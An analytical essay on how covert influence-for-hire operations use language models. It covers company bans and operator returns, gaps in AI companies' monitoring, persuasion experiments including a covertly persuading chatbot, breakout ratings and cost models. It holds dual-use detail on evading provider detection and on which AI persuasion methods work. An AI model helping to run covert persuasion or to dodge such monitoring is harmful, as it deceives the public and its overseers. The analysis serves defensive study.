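A2Z is the best-documented case of what happens when a company cuts off an operator. OpenAI banned the network in early June 2024 and shared information with other companies. The social media accounts it had identified then stopped posting, including during elections in the EU, Britain and France. Some started again in late August. A few of their new posts looked machine-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models. By the following spring the same actor was using Claude, and Anthropic banned that actor too.

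The gap of nearly three months is much longer than the hour or two that Musser allowed for regaining access, which assumed a person would open a new account and carry on. A2Z's software sent requests to the model at several stages, so the ban interrupted all those stages at once, and OpenAI argues that this made the operation unusually easy to disrupt. Presumably the operators had to rewrite part of their system for another model and test it, though a second migration would probably go faster.

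The ban may not fully explain the silence. A client could have stopped paying, or the operators could have decided to lie low after noticing an investigation. Pauses can be hard to interpret. Meta saw daily activity from the Social Design Agency's Doppelgänger campaign stop suddenly in late January 2026 for more than a month, and gives no cause. The campaign resumed in March with the same tactics, aimed at Hungary before its election. In late May it went back to targeting France and Germany, but no longer targeted Israel.

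Other operators came back to the company that had banned them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) announced the first ban on the Russian marketing operation, and a year later OpenAI banned it again. By then the operators were using ChatGPT to make far fewer images and more video scripts, and were using other companies' tools to make the videos. Viginum had also noticed the fall in AI-generated images, and dated it from the reports Meta and OpenAI published in 2024. Publicity may therefore have changed the operation's methods in a way the ban alone would not have.

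OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes the ban on accounts from an Iranian operation that had been writing articles and comments in English and Spanish. The June 2025 report lists STORM-2035 among the operations that had returned.

These three operators all resumed work after losing access, one with a different supplier and two with ChatGPT again. Three cases are too few to estimate how often banned operators return, and they include only returns that somebody noticed. When a banned operator disappears, the company that banned it can't tell whether it gave up or moved to a model on its own computers.

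The return to ChatGPT is odd if operators pick the cheapest safe tool. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and China, so the Russian and Chinese users had to connect through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach a service that monitored them. OpenAI found it ironic that Chinese operators had used an American model to criticise American AI, and could not say why they had done so. An earlier OpenAI investigation had found that China's "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models running locally. Operators may use ChatGPT out of habit or convenience, or individual employees may use the chatbot they like.

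How much a ban disrupts an operation depends on what the operator used the model for. A2Z used it to write, translate and proofread, and lost all three capabilities in one day. The people behind Dark Clark lost help with their reports and forgeries, but their local researchers and invented institute did not depend on ChatGPT.

Platform bans have a similar record. Meta publicly tied Doppelgänger to the Social Design Agency in 2022 and has been removing its accounts ever since. By 2026 the firm was also running smaller campaigns with different tactics. Meta removed ten Facebook accounts, seven pages and four Instagram accounts from one that promoted fake local news brands in the EU and Ukraine. Meta argues that this constant pressure lowers the quality of the firm's work and the number of people it reaches. That is plausible, but the firm is still in business after four years.

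### What the companies can't see

OpenAI sees only requests to its own models, so it can't see what an operator does with Claude or with an open-weight model on a private server. Outside researchers noticed Storm-1516's apparent use of Llama 3. Model makers' reports therefore contain little about the operators who are most careful to avoid monitoring.

Operators' use of models is also hard to assess when they use several, because each company sees only the use of its own. OpenAI knew that the Stop News videos came from other companies' tools but could not confirm which. In Dark Clark's case, OpenAI saw mostly reports, perhaps because the operators mainly wanted a model for paperwork, or perhaps because they produced some of their propaganda elsewhere. The local staff's research supports the first explanation for the centre's own publications, but it doesn't account for everything else the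 operators might have put out.

Because many requests seem harmless, OpenAI looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each request. A marketing agency that does mostly honest work and an occasional covert job will be harder to recognise than an operation that does only covert work. Commercial firms are therefore probably under-represented in the reports.

The companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic said it chose its cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, which favours unusual uses over dull ones such as translation. OpenAI had a stake in its June 2026 cases because it needs data centres and one of the networks had spread false claims about OpenAI's security. Its evidence that the accounts were fake may still be sound, but the report doesn't show how these cases compare with others that OpenAI found and left out.

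Meta found some identifiable use of generative AI in every network in its August 2026 report. It counts even a single AI-generated profile photo, so the figure includes operations that barely used AI as well as fully automated ones. Meta also concludes that its detection methods still work against AI-assisted networks, because it caught these ones through their behaviour and technical traces. However, the report would not include any network that had successfully hidden those traces.

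The companies' findings are also not independent of each other. OpenAI's first investigation of Stop News began with clues from a Meta report. Two years later, OpenAI banned the Burke Institute's promoters, as its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes, and Meta used information from OpenAI to find the network on its own platforms. Sharing leads helps enforcement, but two reports on the same operation may rest on a single discovery, and an operation that neither company finds on its own can stay hidden from both.

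Leaks avoid some of this bias because they come from inside the firm and can cover every tool it uses, though they may repeat the firm's inflated claims. The most useful record would be a firm's bills and usage logs for all the models it uses, matched to the posts it published.

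## Do language models make influence more effective, or only cheaper?

An influence operation changes opinions only if it reaches people and then persuades some of them:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

A language model could increase the number of people an operation reaches or the share of them it persuades, and the gains multiply. A firm that reaches 20% more people and persuades a 10% larger share of them persuades 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times as many. If no real people read the posts, the firm persuades no one, however good the writing is.

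Most experiments test only persuasion, because reach is harder to study from outside. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

### Propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful comparison, and it used GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six short articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two from the original, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. Each participant read articles on two of the topics and rated a main claim from each, such as that most US drone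 strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read an original propaganda article. The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 points and the originals by 23.0, which makes GPT-3 about 83% as effective. Marginal uplift should be measured against the originals, because the propagandists already had them, and by that measure GPT-3's uplift was slightly negative.

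A little human help raised agreement to levels not significantly different from the originals. It reached 45.6% when the researchers dropped two articles that missed the point, and 46.4% when they instead gave the model a better-written prompt. Agreement was highest, at 52.7%, when they used the better prompt and kept only the best of the three articles on each topic. But they chose the best articles using the survey results, so some probably scored well by chance, and a propagandist would have to guess or run a similar survey.

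Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well, which is a safe assumption. The harder problem for a firm is getting anyone to read a whole article, and the study didn't test this because the survey gave participants the article to read.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Conversation gives a model more chances to persuade because the model can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Post-training (further training of a finished model) increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments or using a larger model mattered less. The weaker effect of personalisation is a problem for companies such as GoLaxy, whose plans centred on messages tailored to individuals.

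The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 claims. That loss of accuracy might deter an honest campaign but probably not an influence-for-hire firm. The firm also wouldn't need a model maker's permission, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model.

Hackenburg also led a study at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford that compared models with human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or a model argued for a British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The 56 human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

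| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 points |

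In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

The models beat the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. Claims seemed to help persuade people whether or not they were true.

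The limited model is the closest match to what an influence-for-hire firm could post from a fake account. It still moved people about twice as far as ordinary online workers did, and they are the relevant comparison because troll factories hire ordinary people rather than debate champions. This is the best experimental evidence that a model could make hired influence more effective as well as cheaper. But the limited model was talking with an attentive partner, for more than six exchanges on average.

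When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A client trying to win an election would need the conversations to happen shortly before the vote or repeatedly, and nobody has shown that repeating them makes the effect last.

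### Eight weeks of covert argument

Survey participants talk about politics because researchers ask them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without such a request. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

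For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view.

The covert chatbot shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the direction it argued, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. On that question alone the covert effect could be zero (95% interval: −1.6 to 3.7), although a three-question index showed a small effect. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on the index's five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. That is very close to the unrestricted models' result against the debaters, so the two studies give similar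 estimates of how much a conversation can shift people's views when they are paying attention to it.

The covert chatbot did poorly on both factors in the formula. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a topic related to work, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the topic mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

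Persuasion was weak even among people who received the message. Velez and colleagues estimate that its effect on them was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

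Some of the gap comes from timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the previous day, the covert effect was about three times as large as it was overall, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. Those people are not a random sample, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

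Users of the covert chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

If an open conversation moves 21 people in 100 and a covert campaign moves one in 100, the open method moves more people overall once more than about 5% of the same audience agrees to talk. This assumes that volunteers are as easy to persuade as the people in the experiment. They may be harder to persuade, since people who choose to discuss politics tend to hold firmer views.

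### Could a firm sell conversation?

These results transfer poorly to hired campaigns, because influence-for-hire firms mostly sell short comments, fake news pages and bought attention. A reader may see a comment for two seconds and never reply. The experiments don't show how much a model improves that comment, so multiplying a firm's claimed views by 21% would not be a valid estimate of its effect.

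Firms have begun to move towards conversation. The personas that Anthropic found replied to real users, and BlackCore advertised bulk private messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. To make conversation a main product, a firm would need a cheap way to find people willing to talk for fifteen minutes without pay.

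Finding people to talk to was a bigger obstacle than the cost of labour. At Cyber Front Z's wages, a worker would cost between 33 and 65 cents for a 14-minute conversation, though one who writes good English would cost more. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation, of which $3.63 went on advertising to find participants. Replacing the worker with a model would therefore save less than a dollar from a total of several dollars per conversation. A firm could contact strangers directly instead of advertising, but it would then need accounts that could send large numbers of messages without being suspended.

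A firm using fake human personas also has to choose between seeming human and being more persuasive. The models beat the coached debaters only when they sent long replies almost instantly, which no human could do. Participants rated the slower, briefer version as more humanlike but thought its arguments were weaker. The firm could avoid this choice by openly offering a chatbot and concealing only who paid for it.

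Clients might also need to pay for changed opinions instead of activity. SDA reports comments and views, which are easy to count. To show that conversations had changed opinions, a firm would have to survey the people it had talked to and a similar group it hadn't, which is awkward for a covert operation.

### One site before and after AI

Wack and colleagues found a real Russian influence operation that switched to a language model partway through. Its site DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. It then used a model to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. One article included a notice that GPT-3 had written it.

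The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before. (They left out two slow months just before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger.)

Cheaper writing can't be the whole explanation, since the site had been copying its text. The model let the operators add the slant they wanted to ordinary news stories, which gave them many more sources. It also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish. But Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators simply decided to expand the site at the same time.

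The range of topics widened too. Average entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of guns and crime increased sharply, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They couldn't tell whether the operators planned this or it was a side effect of using the model.

The articles did not become more persuasive after the site switched to a language model. In a survey of 880 Americans, ten articles about Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it both increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied journalism, so the model had matched professional partisan writers.

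Nobody measured how many people read the additional articles. If readership had grown in proportion to output, the operation would have persuaded 2.4 times as many people. An influence-for-hire firm whose reach depends on its spending would gain much less. The middle estimate is that a firm that uses a model and still reviews its drafts cuts its total costs by 12%, so it can buy about 14% more of everything with the same budget.

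DC Weekly's history makes the larger figure unlikely. The rewritten news was mostly a backdrop for more than a dozen carefully invented stories. One of them, about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and several members of the US Congress. Publishing 2.4 times as many routine articles could make the site look busier, but would not necessarily bring a story like that more readers.

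### Rating how far operations spread

Investigators often use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The examples below are OpenAI's ratings of operations that used its models.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no breakout | A 2026 campaign that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised |
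| 2 | Several platforms with no breakout, or one platform with it | A2Z, Nine-emdash Line, Bogus Bylines' comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | Stop News, in its first assessment |
| 4 | Beyond social media and into the press | Bogus Bylines' articles |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It prompts a government response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence | None |

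The scale is only a rough measure of reach. A false story that millions of people read and reject can get a higher rating than one that persuades a thousand people in a Facebook group. The ratings are also ranks, so a 4 doesn't mean an operation had twice the effect of one rated 2.

Most of the early ratings were low. In May 2024 The Decoder reported that none of the operations in OpenAI's first detailed report was rated above Category 2. Nine-emdash Line, an operation from China, produced many comments on several platforms, but OpenAI found that often the only replies and reposts came from the operators' own accounts.

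Stop News shows how uncertain a rating can be. It got a 3 in October 2024 largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. By August 2025 its main African account on X had only 172 followers. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

That changed in October 2026 with Dark Clark, the first Category 5, and Bogus Bylines' articles, a Category 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these were the first campaigns OpenAI considered high-impact. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Dark Clark's operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima from a fake education office, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile.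 The Peruvian and Polish press covered it, and some reports quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

A model may have helped with the Spanish, but the story spread because the email appeared to come from an official body and the subject was sure to anger people in Poland. OpenAI also warned that Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the rating doesn't confirm every success they reported to their superior. Ratings may also be too low for campaigns that OpenAI stopped early.

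### Better cover or scarce attention?

The best argument that language models make influence more effective starts with their ability to help operations survive by removing the clumsy language and repeated text that used to expose foreign operators. The original articles in the GPT-3 experiment contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written. After DC Weekly switched to using a language model, searching for a passage from one of its articles no longer led to the source.

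A propagandist can vary the wording of a claim and still benefit from repeating it. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people find a claim more believable after seeing it several times. Operators used to get this effect by pasting the same message everywhere. A language model lets them reword the claim each time, so a campaign could last longer and reach more people even if no single post became more persuasive.

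Better writing can also get an operation's articles past an editor. Bot Mutiny reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped Bogus Bylines produce English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This case is particularly relevant because OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm with a client. Antoniuk adds that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. But one of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before they appear.

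Operators who use language models still make some language mistakes. OpenAI found that the Burke Institute's promoters called Germany's "traffic light" coalition "svetofor", a Slavic word for traffic light that an English or German writer would be unlikely to use. Meta also still catches AI-assisted networks by their behaviour and technical traces, which better writing does not hide.

Attention may be scarcer than text, because operators already had more text than they could find readers for before they had language models. Meta called Doppelgänger the largest and most persistent Russian operation it had seen since 2017. But according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*, Meta's analysts had seen little real interest in the fake news outlets that Recorded Future linked to the campaign, some of which experimented with AI. Velez and colleagues controlled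 the chatbot, the home page and the news digest, none of which an influence-for-hire firm controls, and still failed to reach 40% of the people they were trying to persuade.

Among the 30 operations that OpenAI exposed, those that got their content into real media outlets also tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Outlets with a large audience may attract more capable operators, so access to the media may not explain the whole difference.

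Bogus Bylines is a closer comparison, because the same operation used ChatGPT for both articles and comments. The articles appeared in outlets that already had readers and were rated 4, while the comments drew few likes, views or replies and were rated 2. Better English probably helped with the articles, but it made little difference to the comments because hardly anyone saw them.

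## Does a market for hire raise or lower what models add?

A language model adds less for a client who can hire a firm, because the firm could already write fluently without one. Across the whole market, models might add more. Firms already own accounts that can post extra text, they can apply one improvement to every contract, and cheaper labour may let new firms open and take on smaller clients. The evidence for these effects is weaker than the arguments for them.

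### What clients could already buy

Musser quotes the record of a 2020 workshop, held before ChatGPT, where some experts thought human labour might stay more cost-effective than automated text and others thought the opposite.

By January 2020, clients had many firms to choose from. In a chapter of the Swedish textbook *Psychological Defence and Information Influence* (Falkheimer and Pamment, 2025), Darejan Tsurtsumia and James Pamment describe a BuzzFeed News investigation from that month that found firms selling political campaigns in nine countries, from Malaysia to Poland. Some firms employed people to run many accounts each, while others already sold partly automated writing and posting.

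The Social Design Agency (SDA) also used ordinary commercial software. Tsurtsumia and Pamment think much of its automated monitoring came from Brand Analytics, a Russian company that claims to have worked with more than 1,300 businesses and to process 3 billion messages a month. They also think SDA and its sister company Structura probably used a commercial chatbot service to flood chat groups and send Ukrainians fake surveys. A fair baseline for measuring what language models add therefore includes automated monitoring and bulk messaging as well as human writers.

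Cheaper vendors start from a lower baseline. In Recorded Future's test, a model would have improved the cheaper vendor's poor English a lot, but the more expensive vendor's articles much less.

Writing's limited share of the budget also holds down the gain, to roughly 12% of the total on the middle estimate.

### Extra text for accounts that already exist

Accounts and text are complements in the economic sense, meaning that owning one makes the other more valuable. An amateur can write a hundred comments that nobody sees because the account is new, while a firm can post the same comments from accounts that already belong to the groups it wants to reach.

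BlackCore's suspected network had prepared accounts in this way. Viginum lists 32 Facebook groups that the French operation's fake accounts had joined. The accounts joined seven French discussion groups in early September 2025, five months before anyone registered the websites that attacked the candidates. Other groups were for car sales in Kentucky, Canadian politics and a church in Burkina Faso. Joining some of these may have been camouflage, but it also gave the operators a presence where a later client might want one.

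The operators also reused accounts across jobs. Nine followers of the fake Marseille blog's X account belonged to a network that reposted French-language material from ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation, and from a campaign ELNET launched. Viginum does not establish who arranged the reposts.

Owning accounts makes text more valuable, but cheaper text may still make little difference. The network that commented on Scottish politics posted about 1,400 comments in four months. At the labour costs of the two Russian troll factories, people could have written them all for between $100 and $2,100. A firm with 256 accounts could presumably have afforded that, so the cost of writing probably didn't keep the campaign small. Each account posted only five or six of these comments, which suggests that the accounts could have posted more, though that would have made the network easier for a platform to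 notice.

The complement argument is more convincing when a firm has real readers and needs fresh material every day. BlackCore's trainees in Angola may have had real readers, but nobody knows how many of the reactions there came from people.

### One tool, many clients

A firm can spread the cost of software over all its contracts. Musser gives a formula for when a fully automated system pays for itself:

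posts needed = fixed cost ÷ (labour cost of a post − cost of running the model)

Musser's average cost is 44 cents for a handwritten post and 1 cent for a machine-written one, so it takes about 2.3 posts to recover each dollar of fixed cost. A system that cost $50,000 to build would break even after about 116,000 posts, or 83 campaigns the size of the Scottish one. At Cyber Front Z's much lower wages, it would take more than half a million posts. No local candidate would commission such a system for one election, but a firm with dozens of clients might.

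The French operators seem to have invested in automation before they had a use for it in the municipal elections. Viginum found a Facebook test page, created in May 2024, whose posts had titles such as "react 1 30-10", apparently the name of an action and a date. The tests ran in September and October 2024 and started again a year later. Eight of the accounts that took part also commented on a post by a far-right member of parliament with links to a site in the name of the banned Islamist group. Software of this kind can also have respectable buyers. One company that Viginum connects to the same business circle developed a tool for automating LinkedIn comments.

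When clients share a team, one discovery can damage several campaigns. Viginum linked the French, Scottish and Angolan activity through common servers and similar account behaviour. The Israeli network that Meta removed in 2026 probably worked for several clients, who would all have lost their accounts at once. A separate team for each client would have been more expensive and harder to trace.

The advantage of large operations may also be shrinking. Language models write code, so the fixed cost in Musser's formula is falling for everyone, including people who could never have paid a programmer. If the $50,000 system now costs $5,000, its owner needs fewer than 12,000 posts to recover that cost.

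### Smaller firms and smaller clients

Cost shares understate the gain for a very small firm, because the formula assumes that a firm can buy any amount of labour, when in fact it has to hire whole employees. The accounts that commented on Scottish politics also posted in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. At the Internet Research Agency's average pay of $694 a month, hiring one writer for each of the five languages would cost almost $3,500 a month, even if there wasn't enough work to keep them all busy. That is nearly twice what Recorded Future's cheaper vendor charged for a whole campaign. With a model, two people can offer all five languages from their first day.

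A language model writes faster than forum vendors or freelancers, but a firm with two employees could already operate by buying writing from them by the piece.

Stop News's French videos and A2Z's many languages suggest that small teams can do more now than in 2023, but they don't show that the market has more small firms.

The operation in the French municipal elections targeted candidates in Roubaix, Marseille and Toulouse. Its client is unknown, so the small scale of a race like Roubaix's isn't good evidence that the client was small. All three candidates belonged to the same national party, and a single buyer hostile to that party would explain the choice of targets better than three local rivals would. Small clients also aren't new, since Psy-Group worked on a hospital-board election in a Californian town in 2017.

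Prices can't answer the question because the known quotes all date from 2022 or earlier. Staff numbers are only slightly more useful. Tsurtsumia and Pamment found at least 107 people on a leaked SDA staff list, and Britain sanctioned 49 people in 2026 for working there. The lower number doesn't show that SDA dismissed writers, because a sanctions list contains only the people a government could identify.

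### Who keeps the saving?

Suppose a client pays a firm $100,000, of which $15,000 is profit, and a model saves the firm about $12,000. If competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, the client pays $88,000. If the firm keeps it, profit rises 80%, to $27,000. Neither saves money if the firm keeps spending $15,000 on writing and produces nearly six times as much text.

Clients need to compare offers to have a chance of a lower price, but the gap between the two vendors' placement fees in Recorded Future's test suggests that buyers in this market don't do this well. A client who wants secrecy can hardly ask for references or invite public bids.

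Tsurtsumia and Pamment report that SDA and Structura bid separately for Russian government contracts and then sometimes work as if they were one organisation, which creates an illusion of competition. Their patron is Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of the presidential administration, who in 2023 secured €600 million for a network of propaganda companies and non-profit organisations. Much of the money went on propaganda for Russians at home. Kiriyenko approves the network's work and has made sure that its budgets grow. An official in that position has little reason to ask for a 12% discount, but some reason to welcome six times as many comments.

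A forum vendor with many rivals is more likely to pass the savings from language models on to clients through lower prices, while a private firm with a regular client and no close competitor is more likely to keep them. The best guess for SDA is that it would produce more content, because its plans set targets for the number of posts, images and videos.

### What can a client check?

Volume is attractive to firms because clients can count posts but can't easily see whether anyone changed their mind.

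A survey could measure the change, though it would have to be very large. Suppose opinion is evenly split and the client wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level. A standard approximation for the number of people needed is:

people in each group ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

Detecting a change of 1 percentage point, the effect of the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment, takes 40,000 people who saw the campaign and 40,000 similar people who didn't, which together is most of the population of Roubaix. Detecting a 5-point change takes only 1,600 in each group. A government could afford a study of that size to find out whether its contractor was having a large effect, but someone who paid $4,200 for a smear campaign could not.

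*Estimating the Effects on the UK of State Information Influence and Interference* (2026), from the British research centre CREST, usefully separates effort, exposure and effect. Contractors report posts, which measure effort, and views, which measure exposure. CREST finds no adequate method for estimating effect, and thinks that relying on marketing measures of reach is probably misleading.

Firms can also fake exposure. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* reports X's count of 4,135,274 views for a batch of Doppelgänger posts, but warns that SDA may have used bots to inflate the count to meet its targets. In France, Viginum found that 500 Facebook pages liked the fake Marseille blog's first post on the day the blog's page appeared. Many of these pages had no followers and were described as beauty pages. Few Marseille voters who checked where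 the likes came from would have been impressed, but a firm could still include them in its figures for a client.

Some results are easier to verify. In October 2025, staff and politicians of the National Rally, a French far-right party, received alarming WhatsApp messages signed with the banned Islamist group's name, and a news site reported on them. Anyone who had paid for the messages could confirm delivery by reading that report. A placed article is just as easy to check, which may partly explain why clients pay so much more for placement than for text.

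The client may want something other than persuasion. *Viginum Just Wrote a Sales Brochure for Blackcore Disinformation*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that BlackCore's real product is an operation that survives exposure, and that Viginum's report advertises it. But BlackCore's website and LinkedIn page disappeared after the press wrote about them in May 2026. That makes survival a strange selling point, unless the same people are still taking orders under another name.

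### Did the Social Design Agency fool the Kremlin?

Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that SDA misled the officials who funded it more than it misled Western voters. He argued that the firm used anxious Western coverage to do so.

Researchers who have read the leaked files support much of this. In their Lund University study, Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude that some Western analyses overestimated Doppelgänger's impact, and that SDA used the countermeasures taken against Doppelgänger to strengthen its own position. Lyndell judges that the team has had more failures than successes.

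The folder of press cuttings that SDA prepared for the presidential administration doesn't fit either side's argument well. Its best item was the false story about Zelensky's yachts. In December 2023 JD Vance, then a senator, asked on a podcast whether the US should cut Americans' benefits so that one of Zelensky's ministers could "buy a bigger yacht". The effect was real, since a false story had reached a politician who would soon be vice-president. But the story had also appeared on DC Weekly, a site founded by Dougan, who had a different Russian sponsor. Lyndell credits Doppelgänger with the story, but two contractors could each have reported it to Moscow as their own success.

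Tsurtsumia and Pamment don't mention Rid, but their chapter gives one answer. They agree that SDA's performance figures show at best that information spread and people became aware of it, not how people received it or what they did next. They still think it would be wrong to dismiss the firm's work, because the firm often uses the advertising industry's standard evaluation methods. Honest advertising agencies also report impressions and clicks, so bad measurement isn't proof of fraud. But they doubt that firms like SDA could survive in a peacetime economy.

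CREST thinks the Russian operators probably look at the state of the world, believe they are having an effect, and keep investing for that reason. If so, the continued investment can be explained without anyone lying. CREST also criticises Western analysts for judging single campaigns over short periods when Russia may be trying to build up effects over years and through several channels. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who reads low engagement as proof of failure, but such long-term effects are very hard to test for, since almost any change in Western politics could count as one.

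Rid's argument is strongest on SDA's reporting of its own results, since the firm's claim of almost 34 million comments is so hard to believe. But even if SDA exaggerated its results, the campaign may still have had some effect.

If clients pay for counts, a language model might mainly make it cheaper to impress them. This is more plausible if it includes the comments that firms post, and too strong if it covers only the reports they send to clients. Some state operations did use ChatGPT for their reports, but comments are the best-documented use by commercial firms, and writing takes a larger part of the middle budget than research and reporting do. The same machine-written comment can make a firm's post look popular and add one to the total that the client sees.

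### Three buyers

The cost-share formula roughly estimates how much a state, a local candidate and an amateur each save when a model does their writing. Someone who hires a firm saves the fraction of that amount that the firm passes on.

| Buyer | Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own staff | Writing's share of cost | 9% | 17% | 40% |
| | Cut in the cost of writing | 37% | 83% | 99% |
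| | **Saving on the whole operation** | **3%** | **14%** | **40%** |
| Local candidate hiring a firm | Writing's share of the price | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| | Cut in the cost of writing | 37% | 83% | 99% |
| | Fraction of the saving passed on | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| | **Saving on the price** | **0%** | **6%** | **40%** |
| Amateur working alone | Writing's share of time | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| | Cut in the time spent writing | 37% | 83% | 99% |
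| | **Saving in time** | **11%** | **50%** | **89%** |

The state's shares come from the Internet Research Agency's budgets, with no profit margin. The candidate's shares are those of a commercial firm. For all three buyers, the low value for the cut is the time professionals saved in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The middle value assumes that a person reviews every draft and can use them all, and the high value assumes that nobody reviews anything. The fraction passed on and the amateur's use of time are guesses.

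On the middle values, a state could run an operation about 17% larger for the same money. The candidate would save about $14,000 on a campaign at Psy-Group's price of $230,000, or about $260 on one priced at $4,200. The amateur could write twice as many posts in the same number of evenings, but posts from an account without followers may still reach nobody.

A candidate with no firm to hire would be in the amateur's position, with a saving of 50%. If the candidate can hire a firm, the saving falls to 6%. These are percentages of very different amounts, since half of an amateur's evenings is worth far less than a small part of a professional campaign, but they show how much the saving depends on the baseline.

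DC Weekly provides a partial check on the amateur's row. If effort stayed the same when the site's output rose 2.4-fold, each article took about 58% less time, which is close to the middle estimate. But the comparison is rough, because Dougan had a sponsor and the site had previously copied its articles.

For every buyer, the estimated saving depends most on writing's share of the cost or time. With the other inputs held at their middle values, the state's saving ranges from 7% to 33% as writing's share varies, but only from 6% to 17% as the cut in writing costs varies. The candidate's saving ranges from 2% to 17% with writing's share and from 0% to 12% with the fraction of the saving passed on. The amateur's ranges from 25% to 75% with writing's share and from 22% to 59% with the cut in writing time. A better model can improve only the cut in writing costs or time, which matters least for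 the candidate.

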